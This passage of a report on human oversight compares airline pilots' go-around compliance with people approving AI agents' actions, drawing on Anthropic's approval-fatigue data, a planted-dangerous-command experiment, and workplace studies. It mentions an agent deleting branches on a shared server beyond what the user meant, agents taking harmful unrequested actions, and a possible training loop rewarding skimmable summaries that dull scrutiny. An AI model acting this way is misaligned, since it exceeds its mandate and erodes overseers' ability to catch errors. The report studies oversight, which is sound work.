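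Many pilots also consider the rule unrealistic. They think the aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they can still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. Managers sometimes seem to agree. Most airlines require a go-around if an approach exceeds a single limit, but many set their monitoring software to report only approaches that exceed more than one. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the company does not care about the smaller violations.

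Going around can also be dangerous. According to Blajev and Curtis, one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. CAST's *ALG JSAIT Final Report*, from an American government and industry safety group, found that crews typically exceed more limits when they start a go-around away from the usual decision point. Pilots get little practice, since a short-haul pilot goes around perhaps once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Full compliance with a crude rule might therefore cause some accidents while preventing others. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to drop criteria that flag only very low-risk approaches, and to let crews agree on limited exceptions before they descend.

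Managers often did not know how widely their pilots ignored the rule. In a separate survey of 128 managers, only 34 estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 20%. More than a third of managers did not agree that they spoke to every crew that had broken the policy. The response rate was low, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject, so the survey may understate the problem. But a couple of airlines reported that their pilots nearly always complied, which suggests that low compliance is not inevitable.

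### Making it easier to say "unstable"

Among pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. This may be because prompts are more common on worse approaches. Still, more than half of the pilots who landed had not discussed a go-around, although they were as willing in general to challenge a colleague as those who went around.

Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend making the prompt routine. On every approach, the pilot who is not responsible for the decision would call out at set heights whether the aircraft is stable. If it isn't, that pilot would, for example, repeat "unstable" every 100 feet and finally call "go around". The first officer needs less courage to make a call that the procedure requires, and the captain will notice if it is missing. The decision-maker must acknowledge each call but should not answer "landing",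 because that can make a go-around seem no longer possible.

The report also recommends automatic warnings of unstable approaches, which it says could be the most effective measure. A warning alerts pilots who have not noticed the problem, and it does not depend on a junior pilot's willingness to speak up. It also advises managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and to set targets for compliance. Targets can discourage judgement, as naviHealth's example shows, and an airline that sets one before fixing its criteria could push pilots into needless go-arounds. Blajev and Curtis did not test any of these measures, so the case for them rests on the survey and on general psychology.

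### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like many overseers of AI, pilots are trained professionals watching a reliable system whose rare failures can be disastrous. But pilots share the danger with their passengers, while a doctor or claims reviewer who accepts an AI's mistake is usually unharmed. Pilots' record on unstable approaches suggests that even a threat to their own lives does little to make them abort a landing when the danger does not feel real, so employers should not expect too much from making overseers personally responsible.

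Practice is also easier to organise in aviation. A blocked speed sensor causes much the same problems every time, and a simulator can reproduce them safely for thousands of pilots. An employer can build exercises for AI overseers from old cases with known answers, but may have to update them if a new version of the AI makes different mistakes.

An airline can also tell when its pilots should have abandoned a landing, because a flight recorder can show that an aircraft was 25 knots too fast at 500 feet. Few overseers of AI have such a clear limit or leave such a complete record. Pilots have a standard way out, the go-around, which gives them time so they don't have to solve the problem on the spot, whereas someone who rejects an AI's diagnosis often has to supply a better one. An employer could give overseers a similar option by letting them hold a doubtful recommendation for a colleague to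 examine.

Training costs money, and an airline that did more of it voluntarily might lose business to a cheaper rival. The FAA can remove this disadvantage by requiring the same simulator exercises of every American airline. No comparable regulator covers all companies that use AI. Even the AI Act, which requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, does not specify how often they must practise without the AI.

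## Software agents and AI companies: approving machine work all day

A programmer who works with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, whereas a pilot decides once or twice a flight whether to abandon a landing. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, so most measurements of how people supervise agents come from programming. These measurements concern current AI systems, unlike the evidence from cockpits and job centres.

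### How a person supervises an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a payroll program. The agent may first present a plan. It then reads files, edits code and runs commands, asking permission for some of these actions. Finally, it hands over the changed program for review. The programmer can overrule the agent by rejecting the plan, refusing permission, interrupting the work or rejecting the result.

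An overseer who can refuse permission with one click still has to pay attention to know when to refuse. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives an example in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To catch this, the user would have had to notice that the command affected the shared server.

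### How often people approve

Anthropic has published the best measurements of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread, using data from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Users accepted 93% of permission requests according to the company's first article, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

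As with dismissed drug alerts, an approval rate this high does not by itself prove fatigue, since perhaps only 3% of requests were unwise. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they seldom refuse a single command for that reason.

The approval rate also leaves out requests that people have switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off. Too many requests may therefore lead people to turn off the check as well as neglect it.

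An experiment with planted errors gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

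Fatigue within the session explains only part of this failure, since five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may have arrived with the habit of approving everything, and none had their own work to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If the testers who reached 50 requests were mostly those who clicked fastest, the drop from 17% to 5% partly reflects a difference between testers rather than fatigue.

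### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

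Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Watching also works only if the person can step in before the damage is done, and a command can delete a folder in under a second.

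Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because a better agent needs less correcting. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

More worryingly, in other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

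### What a company's data on its own product can show

Anthropic can observe millions of real sessions, including habits that users might not remember or admit to in a survey. But an approval in its records does not show whether the person read the request or whether approving it was right. The company's own model did most of the classifying in the February study, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the conversations by hand. The most detailed figures cover one product that people use mainly for programming.

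Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the August results. It published them to explain why an automated check would replace most permission requests by default, and evidence that people are poor at approving commands supports that decision. Anthropic reported that the check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Another organisation should repeat the experiment, preferably with people working on their own projects. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that moderate design flaws would be unlikely to reverse it.

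### Supervising agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can produce.

Employees' use of agents for "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, says the rise took six months and that meta-work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. The 22% is a share of sessions, not of working time, and only part of it is review. It could rise even while people check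 less themselves, if they ask one agent to check another.

Another widely quoted figure is that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. Neely points out that this includes time after the person has gone home for the night.

The amount of material to review is more telling. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relays the company's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

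| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the material. Much of it is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but someone has to decide which parts matter. The agents are little help with this because, according to one engineer, they ask for help as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones.

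One employee also told the researchers of an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". The company is hiring fewer beginners, whose share of new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry does this, it will eventually run out of the senior engineers whose judgement companies still rely on to oversee agents.

According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Anthropic employees deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This suggests that the agents' code was about as good, but the result would be the same if nobody looked closely at either.

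### Google DeepMind's 88%

A figure from Google DeepMind seems to show much closer human control. In October 2026 the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, the technology news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

The 88% figure shows that AI rarely completed a change without human help, but it is weak evidence of how often programmers overruled the AI. A programmer can steer an agent by telling it what to build and then accept everything it produces. If programmers did that for every change they helped with, the figure would still be 88% and the override rate would be zero. The other 12% does not show a failure of oversight either, since those changes may have been small and safe.

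To learn whether its programmers exercise judgement, Google DeepMind would need to audit samples of both the changes they rejected and those they accepted. Software companies are well placed to do this, because they usually keep every version of their code and can trace a later fault to the change that caused it.

### How agents may wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents adds to these problems. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the task done, so each refusal delays their own work. That person must also keep up with plans, reasoning and actions that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. If they approve without following the work, they know less about the task when the agent next needs correcting.

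Training could make this worse. Companies often train AI on people's reactions to its output. A tired overseer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the company treats those approvals as evidence of success, it will train the next version to produce more such summaries, which give overseers less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but do not document a case of it.

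They want developers to have agents present related actions together for review, ask for explicit confirmation before serious steps, and sometimes have overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, divide long tasks into shifts and drop targets that reward sheer output. They also propose that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. This would be a large change for programmers, who mostly supervise agents working on the programmers' own tasks.

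Some of these measures have drawbacks. An employer could track whether staff approve requests faster and disagree less over time, for example, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge performance. Staff who know that someone is timing them could also leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that agents act while search engines only return results for people to judge. Anthropic's data partly support the objection, since experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners, but nobody has shown that experienced users catch more mistakes.

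### What developers and tutors report

Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed experienced developers about overseeing coding agents in their daily work. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the developers saved time by treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and by assuming that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They also became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

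This may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few individual actions. Checking the plan is efficient as long as the agent follows it. If the agent departs from the plan, an overseer who relies on checking the plan will probably miss the change. Interviews can reveal such habits, but not how many errors overseers miss because of them.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises in a German university's statistics course. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and write feedback on the AI's behaviour. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

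The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. They called it "boring" and "tedious", and brought it up less and less in meetings as the term went on. Their biggest concern at the first workshop was that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. This doubt was largely justified, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their feedback before letting it change the AI. The tutors also disagreed about what the AI should do. One noticed that they had seen something as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

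In week 9 the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' feedback to revise the AI's instructions. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight valued choosing their conversations, and several said sharing them created a sense of community. All but one reported feeling more competent at the task than before. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, and all but one rated the work as no more sociable than before.

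The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and several changes at once, so it cannot show which change helped. It also did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the tutors found. But it does identify a reason overseers might stop caring that is unrelated to blame or time pressure. The tutors read each conversation after the student had received the answer, so for most of the term they could not overrule the AI. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the missing connection between an overseer's intervention and its result. An employer could start by telling overseers what happened after each objection, much as the Boston hospital began sending doctors' comments to the people who could repair its alerts.

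### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often, and only about actions that are serious or hard to undo. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and asks only about the irreversible ones, its overseer gets eight requests. If two of the 1,000 actions are dangerous and both are among those eight, the share of requests that deserve a refusal rises from 0.2% to 25%. The research on airport screening suggests that people find targets more reliably when targets are that common. But the software would have to identify the serious actions, and a person would never see any that it misclassified as harmless.

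Anthropic has tested part of this remedy. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose which method to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also tests whether software can take over most approvals, not whether people judge the remaining ones more carefully.

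None of these studies tested setting aside time for review. The tutors' quota of five conversations a week comes closest, and it kept the workload tolerable but did not make the work interesting. Reserved time would probably help more where people are rushed, as at Anthropic, but an engineer still could not read 424 hours of output a week. An employer would also have to decide which output to review and accept that the rest will go unread.

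Rotation could give people a rest, and it could help them keep their skills if they spend some of their shifts doing the task unaided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, but they report no trial of it among people who supervise agents.

A second human reviewer may add less than employers expect. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and make unrelated mistakes, together they catch about 25%. If both have already seen 50 requests and catch 5% each, together they catch about 10%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the second person may relax knowing a colleague has approved the command. A second reviewer is more useful if they are fresh, have few requests to review and do not know the first reviewer's decision.

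Anthropic's experiment also hints that human reviewers may add little to an automated check. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those 116. But the testers had seen each one among many harmless requests, and they might have done better if the software had sent them only a few doubtful cases. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some staff to review many requests and others to review only the most serious ones, planting the same errors in both sets, and comparing how many each group catches.

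### Objecting to a model or its release

An employee of an AI company may also object to a larger decision, such as releasing a model that seems unsafe. A programmer can refuse a command on their own, but this employee must persuade executives who may lose money by waiting.

Some companies have promised internal channels for such objections. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, promised staff a way to report violations of the policy anonymously, protection from retaliation, and a way for reports about the official in charge to go to the board. Such a channel is more useful to an employee who can point to a broken rule than to one who thinks the company has followed its rules and is still making a mistake.

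California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This duty to reply is valuable because warnings that nobody had to answer achieved little in Israel in 2023.

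But the act does not protect people who overrule AI in everyday work. An engineer who misses a deadline because they rejected an agent's code has not reported a catastrophe. Other California law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct, but poor code is rarely illegal, so whether the engineer suffers for the delay depends on their manager.

The newest commitments concern companies rather than individual employees. AI companies signed these voluntary commitments with President Donald Trump in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

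Like Israel's devil's advocate department, an internal safety team would have to criticise the work of powerful colleagues. The company could put a disputed release on hold until someone answers the objection, as suggested earlier for disputed recommendations. Outside auditors have less to fear from those colleagues, but they may hesitate to upset a company that pays them. They could also examine everyday oversight, for example by planting errors in agents' work and checking whether staff who refused to approve the flawed work later received worse performance reviews.
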